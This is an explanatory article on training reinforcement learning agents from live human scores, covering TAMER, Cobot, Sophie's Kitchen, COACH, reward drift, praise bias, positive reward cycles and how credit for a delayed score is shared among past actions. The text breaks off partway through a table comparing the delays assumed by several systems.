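# Learning reward models from live human scores during reinforcement learning, and why the scores are noisy

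## Training an agent by scoring it as it acts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying things and receiving numerical scores for how well it did. Designers usually write a formula that computes these scores, such as the points in a game. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues give self-driving cars and household robots as examples of tasks that are much harder to capture in a formula than a game is.

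People who can't write a formula for the reward can often tell good behaviour from bad. One approach therefore has a person, called the trainer, watch the agent and score it as it acts. Each score is a single number for what the agent has just done, which the literature calls scalar feedback. Trainers get tired long before most agents have finished learning, so many systems also fit a model to the scores, and this model can then replace the trainer. The model can only be as good as the scores, and live scores are noisy in several ways.

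### One session

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had people teach a program to play Tetris. Trainers watched an ordinary Tetris board as the agent placed each piece, and they could score a placement while the next piece fell. They pressed "p" to approve or "n" to disapprove, pressed a key several times for a stronger score, or pressed nothing. The instructions warned them not to score a move before it was complete. Trainers practiced for about ten minutes, and the real session lasted about fifteen.

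The instructions also tell scorers what to do if the agent isn't behaving as they want: disapprove more readily and praise less until it makes the wanted move, then reward that move heavily. This is sensible teaching, but it means the same move can earn different scores depending on what the agent has been doing lately.

The program predicts what score each possible placement would earn and picks the highest. When a real score comes in, the program compares it with the prediction and adjusts the predictor a little. Other systems use scores differently. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) adds each score to the points from the task itself. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) skips the predictor and uses the score to make the action more or less likely next time.

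The crudest way to collect scores is with two keys. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, had one group click "good" or "bad" after each three-second clip of a robot, while another group picked a number from 0 to 10. MacGlashan and colleagues gave people a virtual dog and a slider running from −50 to 50, with labels such as praise and treats at one end and scolding and a mild electric shock at the other. Zhang and colleagues had the trainer hover a mouse over a window, and the mouse's position gave a score at every step without clicks. Finer scales can carry more information, since a trainer can mark the difference between decent and excellent, but they also depend more on each trainer's own sense of what a 6 means.

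### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A maze game from Zhang and colleagues' experiments illustrates the standard terms. The agent has to find a treasure in a partly explored maze. The *state* is the situation at one moment, roughly the agent's position and the map so far. An *action* is a choice open to the agent, here the next spot to head for. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may give each action a probability instead of naming a single one. The *environment reward* is the reward the task itself computes, here +10 for reaching the treasure and −1 for every step.

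The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ to the power k. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value.

The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The *state value* V(s) is the same expectation when the policy also picks the first action, so it is the average of the Q values in state s, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each action.

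Take a simplified maze of single cells with γ = 0.9, and an agent that stands two steps from the treasure and whose policy is always to take the shortest route. A step towards the treasure costs 1 now and brings 10 − 1 = 9 on the following step, so Q = −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. A step away leaves three more steps to walk, and the same sum comes to about 3.85. The policy always steps towards the treasure, so V = 7.1. (The gap between Q and V, here −3.25 for the step away, is the *advantage*, on which MacGlashan and colleagues built their method.)

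A *reward model* is a function, fitted to the trainer's scores, that predicts the score of new behaviour. It is usually fitted by *regression*, which adjusts the function until its predictions are as close as possible to the scores the trainer gave.

It is unclear which of these quantities a human score corresponds to. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer already considers a move's long-term effects, so their agent maximises only the predicted score of its next action, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Zhang and colleagues treat the score as another reward to be summed over time. With that approach, if a trainer scored a step highly because treasure lay ahead, the agent would be credited for the treasure twice, once in the score and once on arrival.

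### Live scores and comparisons made afterwards

The best-known way of learning from people today uses comparisons of recorded behaviour rather than live scores. In the usual cycle, as Kaufmann and colleagues describe it, the agent acts for a while and the system stores recordings of what it did. The system then picks pairs of recordings and asks a person which is better. Each answer yields a *preference pair*, which is two recordings labelled to show which is better, or that neither is. A reward model learns from the pairs, the agent trains against the reward model, and the new behaviour supplies the next batch of recordings.

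Comparing behaviors doesn't require people to give numbers, which Kaufmann and colleagues point out are hard to keep consistent. The person can also answer at their own pace and doesn't have to judge everything the agent did.

An agent that learns online, changing its policy while it acts, doesn't produce pairs of finished behaviours that a person can look at together and compare. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) gives this as the reason for starting from live scores, which it later turns into comparisons. A trainer watching live sees one course of events, once. To compare the last five seconds with something from two minutes ago, the trainer would have to stop the agent or stop watching it.

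The distinction is a little less sharp than that. In the cycle that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, answers can arrive asynchronously, and they guide the next round of a training run still in progress. But the agent can't learn from them, within a second or two, that the turn it has just taken was a bad one.

Numerical scores don't have to be given live either. In the experiment with human users in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), people scored recordings while seeing four earlier recordings and their scores on the screen. They could revise the old scores or skip a recording that was too hard to judge. A live trainer has none of this help. The agent has moved on, and the trainer can only rely on memory of what a 6 meant a few minutes ago.

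### A model of what a score measures

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, treat human feedback as a measurement whose result depends on the condition of the person (how much they know, how tired they are), on the interface and on the agent. A stripped-down version for live scores fits on one line:

f(t) = gₜ( w(t − d) ) + e(t)

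Here f(t) is the score at time t, and w(t − d) is the worth of what happened d seconds earlier. The function gₜ is the trainer's personal scale at time t, which turns "fairly good" into a 6 or a 7, and e(t) is random error. Each of the familiar problems with live scores corresponds mainly to one part of this formula.

The delay, d, is the time between an action and its score. If d is set wrong, an accurate score is assigned to the wrong action. MacGlashan and colleagues put human reaction time at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot makes a decision every 33 milliseconds, so between six and 24 decisions pass before the score for one of them arrives. After trying their own tasks, Zhang and colleagues chose a shift of one second for the mazes and two for a bowling game.

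*Drift*, represented by the small t on g, is a change in the trainer's standard over time, so the same behaviour gets a different score later. In 2009, Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but they had not tested this.

*Policy-dependent feedback* changes w, the worth that the trainer has in mind. That worth may not depend on the action alone, because people also judge the action against how the agent has been behaving. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes trainers as rewarding improvement on the learner's current competence. In an ordinary session, this effect is very hard to tell apart from drift. The agent improves during the session, so a falling score for the same move could come from either, and one can't identify the cause from the scores alone.

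The *personal scale* is g, which differs from one trainer to the next. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues found in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* that people with the same goal scored the same robot mistakes by different rules. The scale can also be uneven. Yu and colleagues note that the step from 3 to 5 may feel different to a trainer from the step from 5 to 7, although regression treats the two as equal.

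*Inattention* mostly adds to e(t), and how much harm it does depends on the interface. With two keys, a distracted trainer tends to press nothing. Knox and Stone's program ignores silence because the trainer may be looking elsewhere or may have quit. A hovering mouse gives a score at every step, whether or not anyone is watching. Inattention can also be systematic. Kaufmann and colleagues mention "straightlining", in which survey respondents give the same answer regardless of the question. A trainer who does this flattens the scale, which changes g.

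### Why the kind of error matters

Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, a certain move has a true value of 0.2, and the trainer's random error has a standard deviation of 0.4. A single score will then be negative about three times in ten, even though the move is mildly good. Averaging 16 independent scores reduces the standard deviation to 0.4/√16 = 0.1, and the average is negative only about 2% of the time.

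If the trainer's standard rises by 0.5 before the scoring starts, the average of 16 scores is around −0.3, with the same spread of 0.1. With 1,600 scores, the spread falls to 0.01 but the average is still around −0.3, so more data of the same kind makes the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

If the shift applied equally to every action, an agent that simply picks the highest predicted score would still choose the same actions, because their order would not change. An agent that adds the scores to environment reward could behave differently. In the treasure maze, each step carries a penalty of 1, and a trainer who always scores 0.5 too high cancels half of it. In live training, though, the shift rarely affects all actions equally. Suppose the agent tries the 0.2 move mostly in the first few minutes, under the lenient standard, and discovers a better move worth 0.5 only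 after the standard has risen by 0.5. The scores then average about 0.2 for the worse move and 0 for the better one, so regression on all the scores together will rank the worse move higher.

Assuming that the errors are independent is also generous. When the mouse has hardly moved, scores half a second apart are nearly copies of each other. If every pair of the 16 errors has a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the standard deviation from 0.4 to only 0.29, and adding more scores with the same correlation cannot bring it below 0.28.

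*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) measured a shifting standard outside live scoring. People rated research ideas in two waves, and the AI-generated ideas in the second wave got raw ratings 0.29 points higher than those in the first. But the rating of one human-written idea, included unchanged in both waves, rose by 0.44. After correcting for that shift, the researchers found no improvement in the AI-generated ideas. They could detect the shift only because they had kept one idea fixed, and a learning agent doesn't normally repeat its old mistakes on request so that someone can check the trainer's standard.

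Much of the field has worked as if all errors in human feedback were random. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, write that most methods assume people are noisy but unbiased, and argue that real feedback is personal, depends on context and changes over time. Tests of robustness often share the assumption. One such test, in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), moved a random share of simulated ratings up or down one class with equal probability. The paper's method did about as well with 80% of the ratings disturbed as an older method did with 10%. This is strong evidence that the method can handle errors that cancel out, but little evidence that it can handle a trainer who gets stricter over ten minutes, because those errors all point the same way.

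Every system that learns a reward model from live scores can be judged by how accurately the model predicts those scores and whether it still gives good guidance on behaviour that the trainer never saw.

The first is easier to test. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, held out one in five of the agent's recorded runs while fitting their model, then checked its predictions on those. But the held-out runs come from the same few minutes as the rest, with the same trainer and an agent that was still fairly bad at the task. After the trainer leaves, the agent keeps changing toward whatever behavior the model scores highly, including in situations the trainer never scored.

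How accurately a reward model predicts the trainer's scores doesn't determine how well it guides the agent. If the trainer would score two moves 0.3 and 0.4 and the model predicts 0.7 and 0.8, both predictions are far off, but an agent choosing between the moves still picks the right one. If the trainer would score them 0.34 and 0.36 and the model predicts 0.36 and 0.34, the predictions are nearly perfect, but the agent picks the wrong one. A model can also learn to predict a bored trainer's scores very well and still be useless for training the agent.

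## Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen: human praise used directly as reward

Two early experiments, Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen, did not use a reward model. They passed human scores directly to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as if the task itself had computed them. Such an algorithm assumes that each score refers to what the agent has just done and that a higher total means a better agent, but the trainers' scoring violated both assumptions.

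### Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-based virtual world, founded in 1990, where people move between rooms, talk, and type verbs such as "hug" to act on one another. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a software agent that spent most of its time in the Living Room, one of the main public rooms. From 10 May to 10 October 2000, Cobot picked one of nine actions every few minutes. It could stay silent, start a topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two people to each other. The other two actions started a "roll call", a local word game in which everyone who agrees with a phrase joins in. Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and hugs and spanks counted as weaker rewards and punishments.

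Cobot credited each score to its most recent action. It learned with a policy gradient method, which uses each score to make the action more or less likely in similar situations. Cobot kept a separate policy for each person and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, so that a few people who scored often couldn't dominate its behavior. Cobot also replied when people spoke to it, but the learning algorithm didn't choose those replies. Users sometimes scored them anyway, which added noise because the scores were credited to the wrong action.

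Over the five months Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions, and 254 people scored 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Most people lost interest quickly (218 gave 20 scores or fewer), but one person, "User M", scored 594 actions. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, compared the learned policies with the scores behind them. User M liked roll calls, and the policy learned for User M chose them 99% of the time. User S scored 69 actions and preferred comments on the room, which the policy learned for User S chose 38% of the time, compared with 11% if it had chosen at random among the nine actions. Whenever either person was present, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that person's preferences. For most of the others, the policy stayed close to random, which is unsurprising because 20 scores spread over nine actions is only about two per action.

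Average reward usually rises when reinforcement learning succeeds, but Cobot's fell. People also gave less total feedback per action, counting both praise and punishment, so the drop wasn't simply a shift from praise to punishment.

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people's tastes change, and novelties in LambdaMOO tend to become irritating. The second is that people stop scoring once the agent does what they want. Suppose someone gives +1 to every second roll call in the first week, but to only one in twenty by the third month. If silence counts as 0, the average score of a roll call drops from 0.5 to 0.05, even though neither Cobot's behaviour nor the person's opinion of it has changed.

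Isbell and colleagues cite Users M and S as strong evidence for the second explanation, because both scored less often as the experiment went on, even though Cobot had learned their preferences. This is suggestive, but the log would look the same if the users had merely grown tired of typing "reward", or if their feedback was policy-dependent, meaning that they praised improvement and stopped when the agent stopped improving.

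An agent can learn some preferences that look fickle. "User O" seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when several had just occurred. Cobot's state description included recent roll calls, so its policy could learn this pattern. Without that information, the same scores would have looked inconsistent.

### Sophie's Kitchen

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, ran a more controlled experiment. Eighteen people each trained a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake, and earned $5 to $10 depending on how much of the task Sophie could then do alone. The kitchen held flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, which gave about 10,000 possible states with two to seven actions in each. Trainers dragged the mouse up or down to set a score between −1 and 1 while Sophie kept working. A disaster, such as putting the eggs straight in the oven, automatically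 gave Sophie a reward of −1 and restarted the attempt.

The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of the action value Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each action it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 × [ r + 0.75 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available there. The learning rate, 0.3, sets how far each update moves the estimate, and 0.75 is the discount factor.

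The trainers could also click on an object to show what a score was about. The algorithm ignored this and treated all scores alike, because Thomaz and colleagues had added the feature only to find out what people meant. The instructions described the scores as feedback, but many trainers used them to tell the agent what to do next. Eight trainers gave fewer than half of their object-specific scores to the object the agent had last used. Fifteen of the 18 gave positive scores to an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while the agent was facing it. These scores are clearer evidence of guidance, since leaving an empty bowl or tray on the shelf is never part of baking a cake and a positive score for it can only mean "pick this up".

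These are *anticipatory scores*, and the update rule credits them to the wrong action. For example, when all the estimates are still 0, the agent turns to face the shelf, and the trainer gives the bowl +1, hoping the agent will pick it up. The value of *turning to the shelf* rises to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays at 0. A correction for human reaction time would make this error worse, because it would credit earlier actions, and the trainer is scoring one that hasn't happened yet.

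It is harder to judge how common anticipatory scores are in general. Thomaz and colleagues could recognise them only when trainers clicked on an object, and clicking on objects encourages trainers to point at the next one. Many people also gave up on object scores during the session because the scores "did not seem to be working". Still, giving trainers a separate way to guide the agent seems to help. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) added one and found significant improvements on several measures in a second user study.

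The trainers also praised more than they punished. On average, 69.8% of a person's scores were positive. This imbalance appeared in the first quarter of training, before the agent was behaving correctly, which counted against Thomaz and colleagues' first suspicion that trainers were praising the agent's improvement. Some trainers said they thought the agent would learn better from praise. Others may have stopped punishing the agent because punishment produced no visible reaction.

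In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone found the same surplus of praise in their earlier data from 27 people teaching Tetris and 19 teaching a driving task. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more praise than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the trainers of the eight Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment.

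Based on earlier work, Thomaz and colleagues expected feedback to dwindle in Sophie's Kitchen, but the number of scores per action (0.77 on average) rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, people said they gave more scores because they noticed that the scores were helping. This doesn't contradict the Cobot findings, since these trainers were paid by results in a single session, whereas Cobot's were volunteers in a chat room over five months. Whether feedback dwindles depends on the setting, and a system designed to expect a decline could misread a trainer who starts slowly and gives more feedback later.

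All but one of the 18 succeeded in teaching the task. In a small simulated kitchen, then, misdirected and overgenerous scores were good enough.

### How praise can stop an agent from finishing

A surplus of praise is harmless in many tasks, but it causes problems when the task ends at a goal and the agent maximises the sum of future scores. A *positive reward cycle*, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit, is a sequence of actions that returns the agent to where it started and earns more praise than punishment on the way.

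Suppose an agent stands next to the goal. It can finish for a single score of +1, after which the episode is over and no more scores come. Or it can walk in a circle that earns +0.5 a step. With a discount factor of 0.9, circling forever is worth

0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5

which is five times as much as finishing. Nor does it pay to circle for a while and then finish. Circling for n steps first is worth 5 − 4 × 0.9ⁿ in total, which is 1 for n = 0 and about 3.6 for n = 10, and keeps growing towards 5. Another lap is always better.

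A cycle that earns r per step is worth more than a final score of G whenever r / (1 − γ) is larger than G. If the cycle earns 0.5 per step, the trainer would need to give more than 5 for finishing at γ = 0.9, and more than 50 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, no finite score is enough. At γ = 0, the agent compares only the immediate rewards, +1 and +0.5, and finishes. In Sophie's Kitchen, where γ = 0.75, the final score would have to exceed 2, but the slider only went up to 1. A trainer who sees the agent going in circles can stop praising it, which may partly explain why nearly every trainer got the agent to finish the cake. But a reward model fitted to the earlier scores will keep predicting +0.5 for each step of the cycle.

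This can happen even if the trainer doesn't approve of circling. Suppose an agent is two steps from the goal, and its trainer gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Pacing forward and back earns 1, then −0.5, then 1 again, and so on, for a discounted total of (1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.9, so the agent will pace. If the trainer gave −1 for each step back instead, pacing would earn only about 0.5, and the agent would walk to the goal.

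### Testing it with different discount factors

When the reward comes from a formula, designers rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone noticed that people working with human scores had mostly used lower values, apparently without remarking on it. Cobot used 0.7, Sophie 0.75, and Knox and Stone's own method, TAMER, 0. One project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a score one second ahead counted only about 13% as much as an immediate one.

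In their first test, Knox and Stone used the driving task, in which a car has to accelerate back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They froze reward models fitted to the scores of 19 trainers and had a new agent learn from each at a range of discount factors. Every attempt stopped after 400 steps. By the end of training, the agents failed to reach the goal with all 19 models at γ = 1 and with 18 at γ = 0.99. Many had driven well at first but got worse as they learned. The agents at γ = 1 were built to maximize total predicted reward, and for all 19 models they collected more of it per attempt than the agents at γ = 0.

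Knox and Stone point out that the 19 people had trained an agent that considered only its next score, and that they might have given different scores to one that also considered later scores. The second test therefore had people train agents with different discount factors live. Online workers taught a simulated robot to cross a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves, by pressing one key for +1 and another for −1. The agent planned over the whole maze about 40 times per move, so its behaviour was close to the best possible for the scores it had received, and slow learning was unlikely to explain a failure.

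In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) reported this experiment again and compared it with a second version, in which an agent that reached the goal returned to the start and its calculation of future reward continued past the goal. A task that ends is called *episodic*, and one that carries on is called *continuing*. The table compares how often agents reached the goal five times within 300 steps.

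| Discount factor | Episodic: trainers | Episodic: result | Continuing: trainers | Continuing: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | best | 20 | good |
| 0.7 | 8 | not significantly worse than at 0 | 21 | similar to 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | worse than at 0 (p = 0.03) | 20 | similar to 0 |
| 0.99 | 7 | worse again | 23 | highest success rate |
| 1 | 7 | far worse than at 0 (p = 0.0006) | 23 | lowest success rate |

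The groups in the episodic version are small, but they line up with the driving results, and the reward models themselves can be checked for cycles. Of the 42 models fitted in that version, 35 contained at least one positive reward cycle, or 83%. (The 2014 article's own summary gives 86.6%, which doesn't match its count.)

Whether trainers gave more praise than punishment depended on the agent's discount factor, γ. At γ = 0 every trainer gave more praise, but at γ = 0.99 and above most gave more punishment. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group explained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Trainers had begun to adapt by punishing more, but half of those who mostly punished still ended up with a cycle in their reward model.

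Restarting the task helps because the agent can keep earning praise after it reaches the goal. In the pacing example, an agent that returns to its starting square on reaching the goal can earn +1 on every step by repeating the route. That is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, against 2.9 for pacing. More generally, adding a constant c to every score in a continuing task adds c / (1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so their order stays the same. In an episodic task, a positive constant adds more value to policies with longer episodes.

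Far-sighted agents also adapted better when the maze changed. Knox and Stone took the agents that had learned the continuing maze and blocked the route they knew. Nine of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99 found another way to the goal, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. With γ = 0, a reward model can only record which move the trainer liked in each square, while a high γ also allows a score near the goal to influence choices made far from it.

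Trainers could instead only punish, which would teach the agent to end the episode as soon as possible. This works if reaching the goal is the only way to end it. Knox and Stone added a pit that is closer to the start than the goal is, so an agent that learns only from punishment can end the episode sooner by jumping in. With the pit in place and γ = 0.99, agents in the continuing version again did much better than those in the episodic one (p < 0.0001, with 15 and 16 trainers).

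All these results relied on an agent that could plan over every square of the maze. Most real tasks have far too many states for that, and the agent mainly updates its estimates for states near its current position. When Knox and Stone gave the agent this limitation in the continuing maze, still at γ = 0.99, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They again attribute the problem to praise. Every estimate starts at 0 and most scores are positive, so places the agent has visited look better than places it hasn't, and it stays near them. The trainer can't correct this by praising moves near the goal until the agent gets there.

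In the episodic maze with the pit, the limited planner did better than the full one (p = 0.04), probably because it was worse at finding the cycles. For practical use, Knox and Stone recommended low discount factors, which require the trainer to teach the agent nearly every move.

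## TAMER: a model of the trainer's scores and the problem of delay

TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") is Knox and Stone's method with a discount factor of 0. They introduced it in *TAMER* (2008) for tasks slow enough that the trainer can score each action separately. In 2009 they extended it to faster tasks, where several actions go by before a score arrives and the program has to estimate which of them the trainer was scoring.

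### The algorithm

TAMER assumes that the trainer has a rule in mind, H(s, a), which gives the score that action a deserves in state s. The program can't see H, so it fits a reward model, written Ĥ, to the scores. At every time step it does the following:

1. It adds up the scores that have come in since the previous step. Call the sum h.
2. If h is not 0, it computes the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the action that the trainer has just scored, and adjusts Ĥ to make the error smaller. If h is 0, it leaves Ĥ alone.
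3. It reads the new state, predicts a score for every available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

In the Tetris version, Ĥ is a weighted sum. The program describes a placement by how it changes the board, using 22 features such as the heights of the columns and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). If Δfᵢ is the change in feature i and wᵢ is its weight, then

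Ĥ(s, a) = w₁Δf₁ + w₂Δf₂ + …

and each score changes every weight by the same rule:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × (h − Ĥ(s, a)) × Δfᵢ

The step size, α, sets how far one score can move the weights.

Suppose that α is 0.1, all weights are still 0, and the agent places a piece that adds two holes and makes the tallest column one row higher. (We ignore the other features.) The trainer disapproves once, so h = −1 and the error is also −1. The weight for holes drops to −0.2 and the weight for height to −0.1. For the next piece, the predicted score is −0.2 for a placement that adds one hole, −0.1 for one that adds a row of height, and 0 for one that does neither, so the agent picks the last of these. A single key press, whether correct or mistaken, changes the predictions for boards the agent has never seen.

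TAMER doesn't learn from moves the trainer leaves unscored, so the trainer can't label a move as exactly average. If the model predicts too high a score for a mediocre move and the trainer presses nothing, the prediction stays too high.

Most reinforcement learning agents occasionally try a random action in case it turns out better than expected. TAMER's agent instead chooses the action with the highest predicted score, and Knox and Stone found that it rarely needs random exploration. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, its predicted score eventually drops below another action's, and the agent tries that one. This relies on the trainer knowing that a better action exists. When the trainer may not know, Knox and Stone recommend a less greedy way of choosing actions.

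### Why a score can serve as a label

A program that learns checkers by ordinary reinforcement learning may get its only reward at the end of the game, and then has to work out which of its moves led to it. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, argue that a human trainer largely removes this difficulty. A trainer who sees that a checkers move will lead to trouble later may punish it even if it loses no pieces. Since the score reflects those later effects and arrives soon after the move, the program can treat it as a label (the correct answer for a training example) and fit Ĥ by the same supervised learning used to train image classifiers.

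This is the reasoning behind the discount factor of 0, which also keeps the agent out of positive reward cycles. The drawback is that the agent can consider consequences no further ahead than its trainer does. Knox and colleagues presented the argument as an untested conjecture, and the anticipatory scores in Sophie's Kitchen are a clear exception to it because they refer to future actions.

The predictions don't have to be numerically right either, as long as they rank the actions in each state as the trainer would. For every state s and every pair of actions, this means

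Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) whenever H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂), and the other way round.

This matters because live sessions are short. With a small step size and a few hundred scores, the predictions may never get close to the trainer's scores. In the Tetris example, the model's new prediction for the placement that earned −1 is 2 × (−0.2) + 1 × (−0.1) = −0.5. That is half the trainer's score, but it already ranks the placement below any that adds no holes or height.

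### Sixty-six lines by the third game

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five knew artificial intelligence well and four had no background in computer science, and none knew which features the program used. Each practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone reported the third. By the third game of that run, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game.

No earlier program had learned nearly as fast. One reinforcement learning method needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. A variant of it reached about 42 lines in its third game but had lost what it had learned by the fifth, and its inventors rejected it. Methods that search directly for a good set of weights cleared almost no lines for the first few hundred games but did far better in the end. A genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games, and another search method reached 348,895 after 5,000.

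The form of the model can't fully explain why the human-trained agents stopped so far below that level, because some of the better programs also used a weighted sum of board features. Knox and Stone mainly suspected the constant step size, which keeps the weights moving with every new score, so they never settle. They also suggested that a weighted sum might be good enough to describe an excellent way of playing but not to predict a person's scores. The trainers may also have limited how well the agents played. The total amount of feedback per game rose until the third game and then fell sharply, although the games were about as long as before. By the end of the fifth game, most trainers had stopped, saying they didn't think they could get the agent to play any better.

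The average is imprecise because it comes from nine trainers and Tetris scores vary enormously. One agent later cleared 809 lines in a single game, which adds about 90 lines to an average over nine. But the claim about speed doesn't depend on the exact figure, since even 30 lines in the third game would have been six times the fastest established method's score at that point.

### Sharing a score among past actions

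A Tetris agent places less than one piece per second, so there is little doubt about which placement a score belongs to. In Mountain Car, a driving task with two hills, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, which is too fast to match a score to one action with the same confidence.

Knox and Stone handle this with a probability density, f(x), over the delay x. The area under f between two times is the probability that the delay lies between them. They assume that each score refers to one time step. Now count backwards from the moment the score arrives. The newest step began t₁ seconds ago, the one before it t₂ seconds ago, and so on, with t₀ = 0. The trainer meant step i if the delay was between tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ, and the probability of that is

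cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ.

This probability is the step's *credit*. The steps cover the past without gaps or overlaps, so the credits add up to 1.

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The lower limit came from research on response times, which suggested that people can't react faster. The density is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 inside that range and 0 outside it, and a step's credit is 2.5 times the part of it that falls inside. For a score that arrives just as a step ends, the credits are:

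| Step | Seconds before the score | Part between 0.2 and 0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0 to 0.15 | none | 0 |
| Second newest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third newest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth newest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The program then compares the score with a weighted average of its predictions for these steps, 0.25 Ĥ₂ + 0.375 Ĥ₃ + 0.375 Ĥ₄, and adjusts the model's weights to bring the average closer to the score. Even when the assumed delay is right, the step that the trainer meant gets at most 0.375 of the credit, and its neighbours get the rest. Many scores together can still identify that step, provided that it doesn't always occur between the same neighbours.

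If a trainer takes 0.9 seconds to respond, the action they meant to score falls outside the assumed range and gets no credit. The whole score goes to what the car did between 0.3 and 0.75 seconds after that action. Suppose the car switched from pushing left to pushing right 0.7 seconds before the score, and the trainer's +1 was for the last push to the left. All three steps that share the credit are pushes to the right, so the model learns that pushing right was worth +1 and learns nothing about pushing left. With a score of −1, it would learn to avoid a push to the right that may have been correct.

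If the car had been pushing left the whole time, the same mistake would hardly matter, because the score would go to a slightly later push in the same direction. A wrong delay therefore causes most harm around a change of action. These changes are important in Mountain Car because the agent mainly has to learn when to reverse. More scores from the same trainer won't help, because the error is systematic.

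### Good and bad trainers in Mountain Car

Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents for three runs of 20 attempts each. Knox and Stone treated the first run as practice and averaged the other two. They compared the results with those of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which learned from an environment reward of −1 per time step. They tuned one version of Sarsa(λ) to perform as well as possible over the first three attempts and another to do so over the first 20.

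On average, the human-trained agents beat the first version throughout. They also beat the second for the first five attempts and roughly matched it after that. Their advantage was much smaller than in Tetris. But tuning the Sarsa(λ) agents took 50 or more rounds of trial and error, which the comparison doesn't count.

Results varied a lot between trainers. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa(λ), while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. Some of this gap is probably luck, since Knox and Stone picked the best and worst trainers using the results of the same runs. Technical knowledge doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

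Differences in delay might explain part of it. The program assumed a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for all 19 people, which suits a quick trainer better than a slow one. Knox and Stone didn't measure each person's delay, so this can't be checked with their data. Zhang and colleagues later found that people with faster reflexes trained better agents in a fast game of hide-and-seek, and they too suggested that quick scores are more likely to be matched to the right actions.

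### Seven settings for the same human delay

Later systems also had to choose a delay. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) used TAMER on a physical robot called Nexi. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a different robot with COACH, which uses scores without a reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to neural networks. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) adapted TAMER to neural networks and had people train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling.

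| System | Assumed delay | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone, Mountain Car | any delay from 0.2 to 0.6 s, equally likely | response-time research for the lower limit |
| Knox and colleagues, Nexi | any delay from 0.2 to 0.8 s, equally likely | earlier TAMER work |
| MacGlashan and colleagues, COACH | 0.2 to 0.8 s in general, but a fixed 0.198 s (six steps) on the robot | Knox's dissertation for the general range |
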